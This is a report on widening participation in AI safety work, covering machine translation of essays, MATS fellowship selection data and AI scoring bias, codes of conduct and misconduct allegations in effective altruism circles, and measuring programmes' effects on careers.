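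The quality of machine translation was still a fair concern in 2025. *Translating Everything with LLMs* describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 4 translated a long essay, *Keep the Future Human*, into 17 languages for about $45 in total. Friends of the experimenter who read the translations found them accurate on the whole but unpleasant to read. The Greek reader thought idioms had been translated word for word, and the French reader called the text "souless". In Polish, a phrase about closing the gates *to* artificial general intelligence (AGI) became one about closing them *for* it. The essay also explains AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and those initials still work in French but became "A-O-I" in Polish.

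Some chapters were also cut short because certain languages use more tokens, the units in which a model processes text, and their translations exceeded a length limit the experimenter had set. The problem was easy to fix, but someone first had to notice the missing passages.

Models have improved a great deal since then, and clumsy phrasing is probably much less common now, though progress may be slower in smaller languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a large gap in ability and safety between a few dominant languages and many others, though it covers models' performance in general, not just translation. The trial included Latvian and Malay, but the experimenter reported no verdict from a native reader of either. Latvian has fewer than two million speakers, well below Open Philanthropy's threshold of five million.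 Funders are therefore most willing to pay human translators for the larger languages, where machines tend to do best.

People will still need to agree on terms, even with better models. In the trial, Claude's glossary for Polish included *dostosowywanie*, the word that Polish effective altruists had agreed on, but the translation used *wyrównanie* throughout. A model can follow a glossary, though, and the experimenter suggests writing and sharing one for each language. A few days of argument over some fifty terms could improve every later translation, so writing a glossary is a much better use of a specialist's time than translating another essay.

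Besides a readable text, policymakers need official wording they can quote and local cases that show why the subject concerns them. In July 2026 the Korean institute also published a guide to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (Korea AISI, *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*, 2026). A company could translate the code by machine, but it would probably trust its own government's explanation more.

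A student who wants a career in AI safety research will need English anyway for most fellowships and jobs, so a translation mainly serves as an introduction. Machine translation on demand helps students who already know which text they want, but it does little for a Turkish student who has never heard of alignment and might come across the idea through a Turkish podcast or search result. This argument for translation is weak in countries such as Norway, where most students read English well.

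Translated essays help people read about AI safety, and machine translation also helps them contribute to discussions in English. Kadoi, a Japanese participant on LessWrong who does not speak fluent English, used DeepL to tell readers there about new AI safety organisations in Japan.

An older objection is that bad translations do lasting harm. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued in 2018 that effective altruists should delay most translation and begin by talking to a few people with key expertise in each country. Open Philanthropy agreed that some languages call for political caution, but saw no reason to delay translation into French, Spanish or Japanese. Cheap machine translation has weakened the case for waiting, because poor versions will now appear whatever specialists do. For example, a Spanish reader who finds nothing better may learn about power-seeking from the article that mistranslated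 it as a search for energy.

Several projects already divide the work between people and machines. *Democratising access to the world's best ideas*, which began in 2026, uses GPT-5.2 to translate essays and human reviewers to check them. *AI safety briefing in PT and ES* describes a news service that uses AI models to select, summarise and translate stories, with different lead stories for Portuguese and Spanish readers. Tlön stopped using human narrators for most of its audio because they no longer seemed worth the extra cost.

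Checking accounts for nearly all the cost of this approach. If a specialist earns $40 an hour and can check 2,000 words an hour against the original, reviewing a library the size of Tlön's takes 325 hours and costs $13,000 per language. On those assumptions, the $653,072 grant would cover this review in about 50 languages but leave nothing for finding readers. A funder starting now would do better to choose fewer languages and spend much of the money on local groups and teachers who can introduce students to the texts.

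## How fellowships recruit and choose applicants

Someone who discovers AI safety through a translated essay usually still has to win a place on a fellowship before doing research with a mentor. The clearest data on that competition come from MATS. An analysis of its selection, dated 10 May 2026 and hosted separately from MATS's own website, gives counts for every stage of its tenth round, which ran in summer 2026. The analysis's commentary sometimes contradicts its tables. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the commentary describes a modest fall in the share of applicants with doctorates over five rounds. The table shows the share rising from 20% to 28% over four rounds and then falling to 8%, in a round whose figures add up to only 75%. The tables are safer to rely on, and the counts below come from the one in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

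| Stage, summer 2026 | People remaining | Measures that could widen entry |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | Invitations, notices on mailing lists |
| Passed a first screen by an AI model | 1,991 | One minimum standard for everyone |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | Fixed scoring rubric, partial blinding, special routes |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | Work tests |
| Received an offer | 126 | Matching that also uses applicants' preferences |

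### Invitations and mailing lists

The easiest inclusion measure is to add a sentence to the advert. When Anthropic launched its fellowship for AI safety research, it "particularly" encouraged applications from groups underrepresented in technology. In its advert for the 2026 rounds, Anthropic says that people from these groups are more prone to imposter syndrome (doubting abilities they really have) and urges them not to rule themselves out. Anthropic uses the same paragraph in its ordinary job adverts, so readers may well skip it. A more specific statement probably helps more. The fellowship's current page says that applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience of machine learning, which removes three reasons for not applying.

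The 2026 advert also required fellows to already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, and Anthropic did not sponsor visas. An engineer in Nairobi without that right could not take up the invitation. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS provides J-1 visas for fellows in Berkeley but no visa support for London.

Invitations also have to reach people who would not otherwise look. In the LASR Labs message to the Women in Machine Learning list, Nawab encouraged people who might "count themselves out too early". Three days later, the message had 35 views in the list's web archive, not counting people who read it by email. MATS (2026) advertised its autumn round on a list for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, using links tagged with the list's name. Such tags let organisers count the visitors from each list. They could combine the tags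 with the gender question on the application form to see which lists bring in women who win places, but no fellowship seems to have published such figures.

A long application can discourage the people that outreach attracts. In its review of the winter 2023–24 round, MATS acknowledged that its demanding process put off some promising people, but judged this worthwhile because mentors' time was so scarce. MATS cut the general application to one or two hours for summer 2026. For winter 2027, it tells applicants to set aside a few hours for two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who reach the coding assessment need another three to five hours. The acceptance rate also fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. A parent with a full-time job could reasonably decide that the chance of getting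 in is too small to justify the hours an application takes.

Returning applicants to MATS tend to do better than first-timers. About 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, and mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Much of that gap could be a selection effect, since people who came close are more likely to try again. Still, mentioning the gap in rejection letters would be easy and might keep some people from concluding after one rejection that they lack ability.

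### Scoring with a rubric

Until 2026, each mentor's group at MATS mostly reviewed its own applicants. In winter 2023–24, acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% with one mentor to 33% with another. For summer 2026, MATS reviewed applicants centrally and had an AI model score everyone against a fixed rubric. MATS describes this review as partly blinded but doesn't say which details it hid.

About three-quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. Research skills made up 50% of their score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. The rubric multiplied the research mark by 0.85 for applicants whose experience was in a field adjacent to the work they had applied for, and by 0.6 for those from a distant field. If two applicants both earned 3 out of 4 on everything, the one with directly relevant experience would score 3.0 and the one from a distant field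 would score 2.4.

A difference of 0.6 can easily decide whether mentors see an application. Applicants on this track who reached the mentors averaged 2.46, and most of those who did not averaged 1.78. In its post advertising the round, MATS welcomed people whom "traditional pipelines may overlook", but many of them will have come from a distant field and lost marks for it. The deduction makes sense only if people from distant fields go on to do worse research. MATS could check this against the ratings that mentors later give its fellows.

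The score predicts mentors' choices moderately well. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compares the empirical-track applicants whom mentors ranked with those who reached the mentors but were not ranked. In a random pair with one applicant from each group, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predicting who will do good research is harder. MATS reports that, across three earlier rounds, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. Any cut-off will therefore exclude some people who would have done well.

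MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* compares several routes for applicants whose scores were too low to advance otherwise. One route advanced 14 people who were in the top 10% on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. This route could help a self-taught programmer with no published papers. Another route sent mentors 118 people whom an AI model had recommended for particular projects. Mentors ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of everyone on the track who reached that stage.

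The coding route may not be as good as it looks. In three rounds, coding scores predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated their work afterwards. Mentors may have ranked those five people because they were impressed by a score that is a poor guide to research ability. But almost everyone admitted had done well on the test, which makes any link between scores and later performance hard to detect.

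Applicants who knew a mentor could still be chosen with a score below the cut-off. One mentor had trained 14 applicants who fell below it, and eight of them were ranked, probably through that mentor's separate selection process. Mentors ranked none of the 892 people below the cut-off who had no special route.

### Bias in AI scoring

When software scores applications, blinding is easy because a program can delete names before the model processes the text. The effect of blinding depends on how names would otherwise influence the model's scores.

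In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than black-sounding ones, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Every later model showed either no clear gap or the reverse. The largest reversals were 3.01 points in favour of black-sounding names and 5.80 points in favour of women.

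Other tests mostly found bias in the same direction. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a study in which 11 models rated women and ethnic minorities slightly higher than white men with the same materials. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more willing to hire women, but most of the models suggested paying them less. Telling a model to be fair and to uphold diversity did not reliably reduce the bias, so adding that instruction to a prompt does not replace removing applicants' names.

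The size of the bias can depend on the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports little bias with simple prompts but a clear preference for black and female candidates once the researchers added realistic details about a company. The Wharton researchers, in contrast, found much the same gaps when they changed their prompts and the setting. A fellowship can't safely assume that either result applies to its own applications. It could check by scoring a few hundred old applications twice, swapping the names the second time, and comparing the scores. It would need to repeat the check with each new model, since Gao and colleagues tested no models later than April 2026.

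Partial blinding can leave most of the gender bias in place. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for opportunities such as promotions and university places. The models picked the woman 56.4% of the time, and still picked her 54.1% of the time when Rozado deleted the line stating gender but left the names. They also picked whichever candidate came first 57.2% of the time, which is a good reason to score each application separately with a rubric instead of asking a model to compare two people.

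If newer models slightly favour women, blinding the models to applicants' gender will slightly reduce the number of women who get through. An organiser who wants equal treatment has no reason to avoid blinding on that account, but it may not help one who wants to admit more women.

Human scorers can choose poorly even when they don't know who applied. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 697 applicants to a teaching fellowship in Ghana. Trained staff graded six essays from 1 to 5 on a detailed rubric, without knowing the applicants' personal details. Staff grades decided who got an interview in one group, GPT-4's grades decided in a second, and staff who could see GPT-4's grades decided in a third. Letting GPT-4 decide raised the share of applicants whom the organisation eventually hired from roughly 15% to 26%. Staff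 who saw GPT-4's grades often overrode them and did no better than staff working alone.

About 60% of those applicants had used AI to write their essays. The rubric did not mention AI use, but staff began to mark such essays down as they learned to recognise them. Reviewers at MATS also seem to have penalised AI-written text before the rules were clear. MATS now bans AI throughout the application unless a particular test allows it, and may disqualify applicants who break this rule. The ban makes answers easier to compare but is hardest on people writing in a second language, who have the most to gain from help with phrasing.

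### The mentors' choice

The rubric and the blinding matter less once applications reach the mentors, who turned away about three-quarters of the people they saw. Mentors read answers written for their own projects and often hold interviews, which can't be anonymous. They also look for different skills, so a candidate with a middling overall score may be exactly what one mentor needs. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in interpretability gave most weight to mathematics and research skills, while those working on the control and oversight of AI systems preferred software engineering and soft skills.

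Work tests are the easiest part of this stage to blind, because a marker can judge code or a short proposal without knowing who wrote it. At MATS, fellows who want to stay for another 6 to 12 months already need a double-blind review of their work so far, as well as their mentor's endorsement. About 75% of fellows continue.

### Pass rates for women and men

The May 2026 analysis also compares results by gender over four rounds. Applicants passed if they received an offer or a place on the waiting list. MATS does not seem to have published pass rates by gender on its website, but the overall admission rate it gives there, about 4–7%, is consistent with the 5.7% in the analysis.

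| Round | Women who applied | Women who passed | Men who applied | Men who passed | Women's share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 126 | 14 (11.1%) | 377 | 31 (8.2%) | 24% |
| 8 | 228 | 12 (5.3%) | 597 | 42 (7.0%) | 27% |
| 9 | 205 | 21 (10.2%) | 484 | 45 (9.3%) | 29% |
| 10 | 430 | 30 (7.0%) | 918 | 76 (8.3%) | 31% |
| All four | 989 | 77 (7.8%) | 2,376 | 194 (8.2%) | 29% |

Women did better than men in two rounds and worse in two. Over all four, 7.8% of the 989 women and 8.2% of the 2,376 men passed, a gap of 0.4 percentage points in men's favour. The margin of error on that gap is about 2 points either way (two standard errors), so the data are compatible with a true gap of up to 2.4 points in men's favour or 1.6 in women's. Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants also passed, but that is too small a group to draw much from.

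The partly blinded central review that MATS used in round 10 brought no visible change in women's pass rate relative to men's. Women's pass rate was 8.4% over the three earlier rounds and 7.0% in round 10, while men's went from 8.1% to 8.3%. Women thus lost about 1.6 points relative to men, but the margin of error is about 4 points, so a modest benefit or harm from blinding could easily have gone undetected. MATS also introduced AI scoring in the same round, so even a clear change would have been hard to attribute to blinding.

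Most of the gender imbalance at MATS is already present in the applicant pool. If women had passed at the same rate as men in all four rounds, about four more women would have passed in total. If as many women as men had applied in round 10 alone, and had passed at the rate women did that year, the number of women passing would have risen from 30 to 64. The increase of 34 is only a rough guide, because places are limited and the extra applicants might have been weaker or stronger than those who did apply. But outreach could clearly reduce the imbalance much more than blinding could. These figures don't show whether a larger applicant pool leads to better research.

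In fields outside AI safety, diversity can depend on both who applies and whom programmes choose. American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors as researchers, reached gender parity in 2023. In *More women than ever are entering MD-PhD programs*, Brass and Akabas attribute this to more female applicants, fewer male applicants and a rise in women's acceptance rate.

Applications to MATS from women who gave their gender more than tripled between rounds 7 and 10, while those from men rose about two and a half times. These figures do not show that MATS's outreach worked. Its invitations may have helped, or the field may have become better known among women.

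### Gaps in the data

Only about 59% of completed applications in the four rounds include a gender. In round 10, mentors passed 189 applicants, 107 of whom had given their gender. The other 82 came from the roughly 830 applicants who had not given it. Nearly 10% of that group passed, compared with 8% of those who had given their gender. If 260 of the 830 were women and only 15 of those women passed, the overall pass rate for the round would be 6.5% for women and 9.6% for men. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but it is consistent with the published tables.

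For rounds 7 and 8, MATS also had to use a proxy for passing because it lacked the record of actual offers it has for later rounds. Excluding those rounds makes little difference, with 8.0% of women and 8.6% of men passing in rounds 9 and 10. Repeat applicants are a smaller problem. Someone who was rejected twice and then accepted counts as three applicants, so the sample includes fewer people than it seems to, and the true margin of error is probably somewhat wider than 2 points.

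The analysis supports few conclusions about race because most groups are small and many applicants in round 9 did not answer the question. MATS would need several more rounds with the same selection process, and more complete answers, to tell a real difference from chance.

### A fellowship where women did worse

Not every fellowship can assume equal pass rates. In *Selecting Talent*, Farré and Ortega (2019) studied about 8,100 applicants to a Spanish fellowship for graduate study between 2014 and 2018. Two experts scored each application, and a panel interviewed the best candidates. Women made up 55% of applicants, but their success rate was 36% lower than men's. A gap of that size at MATS would have put women's pass rate at about 5.2%, which is outside the margin of error.

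About a third of the Spanish gap came from women applicants' lower grades. Among applicants with the same grades, field and university, women's success rate was still 16% lower. Farré and Ortega attribute this remaining gap to reviewers who favoured whichever sex was in the minority in each field. Women did 1.4 percentage points better than comparable men in science and engineering, but 5.1 points worse in health and life sciences, where women are most numerous. These differences came more from the written scores than from the interviews, so fixed scoring categories had not prevented them.

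A gap of 16% would be only about 1.3 percentage points at MATS, and the MATS data are too limited to detect it. As in the Spanish science and engineering fields, most applicants in AI safety are men. If MATS mentors tend to favor women for the same reason as the Spanish reviewers, that could offset a disadvantage elsewhere in the process and make the overall results look equal.

Farré and Ortega also matched the applications to the records of one large university. Women there with high grades were much less likely to apply than men with the same grades. If strong women hold back from MATS too, it could be losing talent before selection even though its pass rates are equal. A general invitation to underrepresented groups may not reach these women. A lecturer or former fellow would address the problem more directly by writing to a particular student and telling her she is good enough. MATS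 could test this by asking its alumni to write to a randomly chosen half of a list of strong candidates, then comparing how many in each half apply.

### What applicants want to work on

Women and men also apply to do different research. Among 719 people who gave their gender when applying for MATS's summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 rounds, interest in interpretability skewed most towards men and interest in AI governance skewed most towards women. Cooperative AI also leaned towards women. One likely reason is the gender balance of the fields applicants come from. Men make up about 80% of people in software engineering and physics, and women about 60% of those in the humanities.

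These preferences make it harder to compare men's and women's pass rates. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 8.7% of people who had chosen the empirical track but 6.7% of those who had chosen policy and strategy. If women still lean towards policy, their overall pass rate could be slightly lower than men's even if every mentor treated them identically. Applicants could choose several tracks, and MATS has not published results by gender within each one, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of track choice from any difference in how mentors treated men and women.

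A fellowship's mix of research therefore influences how many women it admits. MATS made 107 offers to people who had chosen the empirical track and 17 to people who had chosen policy and strategy. Moving places from the empirical track to policy and strategy would probably raise the number of women without any change in outreach or scoring. It would also change what research gets done, and that decision should depend on which research is needed.

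## Codes of conduct and the handling of complaints

A fellow may leave a programme because a mentor harassed her, even if the selection process was fair. Organisers of AI safety programmes, conferences and offices adopt codes of conduct partly to prevent this. A code lists forbidden behaviour, where the rules apply, who takes complaints and what penalties may follow. Athena addressed the same cultural problem by giving women a separate setting, whereas a code covers everyone who attends.

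### How a complaint moves through a code

NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference where many AI safety researchers present their work. Its *Code of Conduct* bans harassment, discrimination, stalking, unwelcome attention, scientific misconduct and disruption of talks. It applies at the venue, on official online platforms and at social events the conference sponsors.

If a senior researcher at NeurIPS keeps pestering a student after she has asked him to stop, she can report him in person, by email or through a web form to a "hotline relations counselor", an experienced human resources professional. Under the conference's *Code of Conduct Procedures*, she should get a reply within 24 hours during the conference and within two weeks at other times. The counsellors seek the facts from all sides and recommend a response. Organisers can then warn the researcher, require an apology or training,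 ban him from future conferences or inform his employer. If they act against him, he can appeal to an Ethics and Grievance Committee.

AI Safety South Africa, which hosted the Cape Town fellowship on cooperative AI, offered more ways to report but less procedure for handling reports. The March 2026 version of its *Code of Conduct* lists a staff member, an outside contact, the executive director and a form that can be submitted anonymously. Unless the report is anonymous, whoever handles it discusses the next steps with the person who made it before acting. NeurIPS may review a case without the consent of the person who reported it. Doing so takes control away from someone who may fear the consequences, but it lets the conference act on a pattern that no single victim wants to pursue.

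| Stage | NeurIPS | AI Safety South Africa, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Counsellors, in person, by email or by form | Staff contact, outside contact, director or anonymous form |
| Intake | Reply within 24 hours, or two weeks outside the conference | No time limit |
| Fact-finding | HR professionals, who hear all sides | No set procedure |
| Decision | Organisers, after a recommendation | Not specified |
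| Sanction | From a warning to a ban, or a report to an employer, funder or the police | From a private talk to a permanent ban, or a report to other organisations |
| Appeal | Ethics and Grievance Committee | The director |

NeurIPS's process is more independent than Cape Town's was, because HR professionals establish the facts and a committee hears appeals, though both presumably answer to the foundation that runs the conference. In Cape Town, someone with a complaint about staff could talk to an independent person, but the code gave that person no stated power to investigate or decide. A complaint against the director could have ended in an appeal to the director. CISAI's *Code of Conduct* (2026) has since made a non-profit, the Cape Institute for Safe AI, responsible for the Cape Town spaces.

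The *Event Code of Conduct* at CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, has guests report problems to the centre's own leadership and gives organisers sole discretion to make someone leave. This arrangement is reasonable for removing a disruptive guest from a lecture, but a long ban that could damage someone's career calls for a fuller process.

NeurIPS and AI Safety South Africa offer an appeal only to people they have punished, so a student whose complaint they dismiss has no stated way to challenge the decision.

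### The allegations of 2023

AI Safety South Africa based its code partly on material from the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement. That team drew heavy criticism in 2023.

On 3 February that year, TIME reported that seven women had alleged misconduct in effective altruism circles that ranged from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. The article drew on interviews with more than 30 people. The women partly blamed the movement, citing its male majority, its mixing of work and romance, and pressure to join polyamorous relationships.

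Some of the alleged events took place among AI researchers. One woman said that when she was 22 and starting out in AI research, a prominent man in the field told her that sexual relationships between older men and very young women were a good way to pass on knowledge. He was nearly twice her age, and she felt he was grooming her. Her roommate confirmed that she had described the conversation.

Another case concerned a San Francisco house shared by effective altruists, AI researchers and company founders. A former girlfriend accused the man who helped run it of sexual misconduct, and his co-leader said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent. He denied both allegations, saying that the former girlfriend had accused him only after a messy break-up and that his co-leader was using the claims to keep control of the house.

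The residents discussed the allegations in a shared document. One estimated that if between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, the chance of living with someone who has is between 27% and 96%. The calculation assumes about 31 housemates, each equally likely to have offended, and leaves out the evidence about the one man two women had accused. The residents then brought in a mediator, who both women felt had cast doubt on them. The mediator said that she believed the women and that they had misrepresented her words. The man eventually resigned as co-leader.

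Nobody in the house had the job of finding out what had happened. *Why effective altruism struggles on sexual misconduct* (2023), a column in Vox's Future Perfect, identifies this as a general problem in informal settings.

Julia Wise of the Community Health team told TIME that harassment had occurred, but asked how anyone could separate a problem with effective altruism from one with the Bay Area or society. She had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. Nobody can tell from these numbers whether harassment was unusually common, because the movement has no membership list and many victims never complain. A complaints system that people trusted more could raise the count. An anonymous survey of everyone who joined a programme, including those who left early, would be much more informative if most of them replied.

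A Bloomberg article the following month, excerpted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*, described a woman who had heard stories of misconduct by male leaders. She said her peers dismissed these as minor character flaws compared with the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later accused an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct and reported him to the police.

### How the Community Health team handled one case

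Effective Ventures, which then included CEA, hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate the conduct of Owen Cotton-Barratt, a member of its British board, and the Community Health team's response. Its American and British boards published their conclusions in 2024 in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*. They found that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger and less influential women. Some could not easily avoid him at the time, including one who was staying at his house. The boards also found that in at least one case he kept trying to contact a woman after she had asked him to stop.

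Cotton-Barratt resigned in February 2023, and the boards barred him from Effective Ventures' activities for two years from that date. He called the overall impression "broadly accurate" and said he deeply regretted his actions, but told the boards the finding about repeated contact confused him.

Wise had received some of the complaints and told Cotton-Barratt that his behaviour was inappropriate before some of the later incidents took place. She was his friend, and she kept the case instead of handing it to a colleague. Her team had no formal policy on conflicts of interest or on when to alert the boards. She told the full boards only after TIME had described Cotton-Barratt without naming him. The boards saw no clear evidence that the friendship had biased her and believed that none of the team's mistakes were intentional. Wise apologised and said she wished she had sought a second opinion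 and contacted a woman whom Cotton-Barratt believed he had made uncomfortable.

*My experience with the Community Health team* praises the team's professional handling of inappropriate touching at a conference in 2021. A single incident at a conference is probably much easier to handle than a pattern of behaviour by a friend on the board.

### Why people do not report

Making a complaint is risky when a fellowship supplies nearly everything a newcomer needs. MATS provides pay, housing, an office and a mentor who may work for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A fellow who reports their mentor may fear losing a reference, and a fellow who reports a housemate may have to keep living with them during the investigation.

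Changing jobs may not create much distance from a colleague either. Soon after LISA opened in 2023, its London office housed Apollo Research, ARENA, BlueDot Impact and an extension of MATS. Someone who moved from one of these organisations to another could still see that colleague every day.

Many of the women who spoke to TIME asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations control the most desirable jobs. One of them, an AI researcher, alleges in *Why I spoke to TIME magazine and my experience as a female* that an AI community in Silicon Valley retaliated when she reported harm. She partly blames the power gap between wealthy AI researchers and young women trying to enter the field.

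Close ties also make it hard to find someone neutral to judge a case. In another dispute TIME described, the mediator was dating the accused man when she advised on what should happen to him. She said she didn't consider it an official mediation.

### Conflict-of-interest and dating rules

The Community Health team began to rely less on one person's judgement before 2023, and Wise says the change is now much better established. *Community Health & Special Projects* describes a review in which the team showed anonymised past cases to outsiders and asked for their views. Caseworkers now check important decisions with colleagues and can hand over cases involving friends. People who contact the team can also ask it to keep a particular member out of their case, according to *Contact people for the EA community*.

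The EA Forum's *Moderator conflict of interest policy* (2025) requires moderators to declare conflicts and to be especially careful when a case involves a partner or employer. Moderators with weaker ties may still give their views. The policy is realistic for a community where almost everyone has some connection to everyone else, but it offers less protection than sending serious cases to an outsider.

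Rules on romance vary in strictness. AI Safety South Africa asked members to consider differences in power before approaching someone, and not to use its chat groups to express romantic interest. It did not forbid mentors from dating their fellows. Apart Research (2025) requires its board members to disclose a relationship with an employee, fellow or regular volunteer within 48 hours. Disclosure lets the board move decisions to someone else, but it doesn't help a fellow who turns down an advance and then worries about her reference. A ban on mentors approaching their current fellows would protect her better, and would restrict mentors only briefly because most fellowships last a few months.

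Organisers also differ on where their rules apply. Apart Research's *Sexual Misconduct Policy and Complaints Procedure* (2025) covers research sprints, fellowships, shared offices and social gatherings. NeurIPS says it is not responsible for behaviour at hotels and restaurants outside its official events, although its counsellors will consider complaints about it. PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy* covers harassment at any time or place, and the group promises a follow-up within three working days. Wide coverage suits a field where colleagues often live together, but organisers will find it harder to establish what happened at a private party than at their own event.

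### Evidence from American companies

In *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, Dobbin and Kalev (2019) studied data on 805 American companies from 1971 to 2002. Because harassment is hard to measure directly but often makes women leave their jobs, they looked at whether women's share of management rose or fell after a company introduced a formal complaints procedure, training for managers or training for all employees. They controlled for other company policies and for trends in each state and industry.

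Complaints procedures did not, on average, increase the share of any group of women in management, and the share of Asian-American women fell. The results were worst in companies where women held less than 6.7% of management jobs, with declines in the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women. One reason may be that women who complain often face retaliation, as 66% did in an earlier survey of federal workers, and that employers rarely move or dismiss the harasser, as other research found.

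Training for managers had much better results than training for all employees. In the companies with the fewest women managers, white women's share of management jobs rose by about 16% after managers were trained. Where women already held more than 37.5% of management jobs, the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women rose by 14% to 16%. Training for all employees was followed by a fall in white women's share. Dobbin and Kalev argue that the results differ because manager training teaches people to spot trouble and step in, while employee training mostly lists forbidden behaviour and treats men as suspects.

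These results are only indirect evidence about harassment. A company might introduce a complaints procedure because harassment is getting worse, which would make the procedure look more harmful than it is. Progress through management also can't be measured in a three-month fellowship, which has no management ladder. But the study is a warning to organisers whose main safeguard is a list of forbidden behaviour and an address for complaints. Training managers did not improve the results of complaints procedures, so organisers cannot assume that training will fix a procedure that works badly.

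In a fellowship, mentors and research managers are the nearest equivalent to company managers. Teaching them to notice and interrupt harassment seems more promising than making the code longer. Dobbin and Kalev also discuss independent advisers who can talk through a victim's options in confidence, much like AI Safety South Africa's outside contact. Another option is an online system that holds a report until someone else complains about the same person. This could work well in a small field, where many women may be unwilling to be the only accuser.

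### Fairness to the accused

People who handle complaints can also harm someone who has done nothing wrong. *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community* (Wise, 2022) describes trying to protect members while being fair to the accused. Wise preferred to keep restrictions as private as possible, so that an unfounded accusation would do less damage to the accused person's reputation. But this privacy prevents outsiders from checking whether a decision was fair. If the team also withholds details to protect the person who complained, the accused cannot respond properly to the complaint.

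The evidence organisers need should depend on how much their response would harm the accused. They can move a fellow to another mentor at her request without deciding who is right, because this does the mentor little harm. A two-year ban can do much more, especially in a field with few funders. Effective Ventures also required its staff to flag any grant application from Cotton-Barratt to the boards, which could veto it. Before imposing penalties like these, organisers should tell the accused the substance of the complaint and hear a reply.

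Effective Ventures only partly met this standard. The investigators interviewed Cotton-Barratt, and he saw a draft of the public statement, but only the boards and their lawyers saw the full report. The boards withheld some evidence because several interviewees had asked for anonymity. That was a good reason, but without the evidence outsiders can't judge whether he is right to dispute the finding about repeated contact.

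Former colleagues defended Cotton-Barratt's character in the comments, and one argued that two years was a long time. Another commenter replied that people who had worked with him as equals could say little about how he treated women with less power. This seems right, and it applies to any complaint about a popular mentor. A complaint that can't be proven isn't necessarily malicious, and PauseAI's policy usefully distinguishes unproven complaints from malicious ones.

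### Rules that nobody enforces

An early proposal, *Code of Conduct for NIPS and Other STEM Associations*, argued that conferences need detailed procedures for handling violations as well as a list of rules. NeurIPS, abbreviated NIPS until 2018, now has both. In *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* (2025), its organisers threatened the maximum penalties for harassment, retaliation or publishing people's private details.

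A written policy can fail when managers do not recognise that it applies. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, published in February 2026, a former CEA employee describes how a colleague circulated a document containing sexualised and private material about her. Several senior leaders received it and took no protective action for about nine months, even though CEA's harassment policy, already revised after an earlier case, required managers to act on suspected harassment.

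When she complained, outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment, but CEA still expected her to work in the same office as the colleague. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under British law and that CEA had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The investigator saw no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and ignored it. After the appeal, and after she told the board she would write publicly, CEA began a process that led to the colleague's resignation.

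CEA's chief executive apologised publicly and accepted that the organisation had made serious mistakes. He said staff had focused on the workplace complaints in the colleague's document and failed to recognise the harm in the rest of it. CEA has since hired a new HR manager and begun training staff.

Outside lawyers had confirmed the harassment months earlier, but CEA still controlled the remedy, so the employee's right to appeal mattered a great deal. The NeurIPS and Cape Town codes do not offer complainants that right.

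Organisers could show that they enforce their rules by publishing how many complaints they receive each year, how long each takes to resolve and what they decide. A fellowship with ten people could not do this without identifying someone, but a dozen programmes could publish combined figures.

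## Measuring whether a programme changed careers

A programme can treat its participants well without changing their careers much. To measure its effect on careers, organisers have to follow participants for years and compare them with similar people who did not take part. Researchers have done this for programmes that help women in economics, engineering and the technology industry. In AI safety, most organisers count attendance and ask participants what they thought of the programme.

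### From attendance to research

A programme leads to research in stages. People attend, find it useful, gain skills, get a job or a place on another programme, and produce research some years later.

| Outcome | Usual measure | When organisers can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Number who came or finished | The last day |
| Satisfaction | Exit survey | The last day |
| Skill | A marked project or a mentor's rating | Within weeks |
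| Next placement | A fellowship, grant or job | 6 to 18 months |
| Later research | Papers, and whether the person is still in the field | Two to five years or more |

*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants in one of BlueDot's courses attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. Markers rated 56% of the projects as high quality, so about 28 of every 100 participants produced a high-quality project, compared with about 15 in the March round. This is an improvement in teaching, but it doesn't show whether anyone's career changed.

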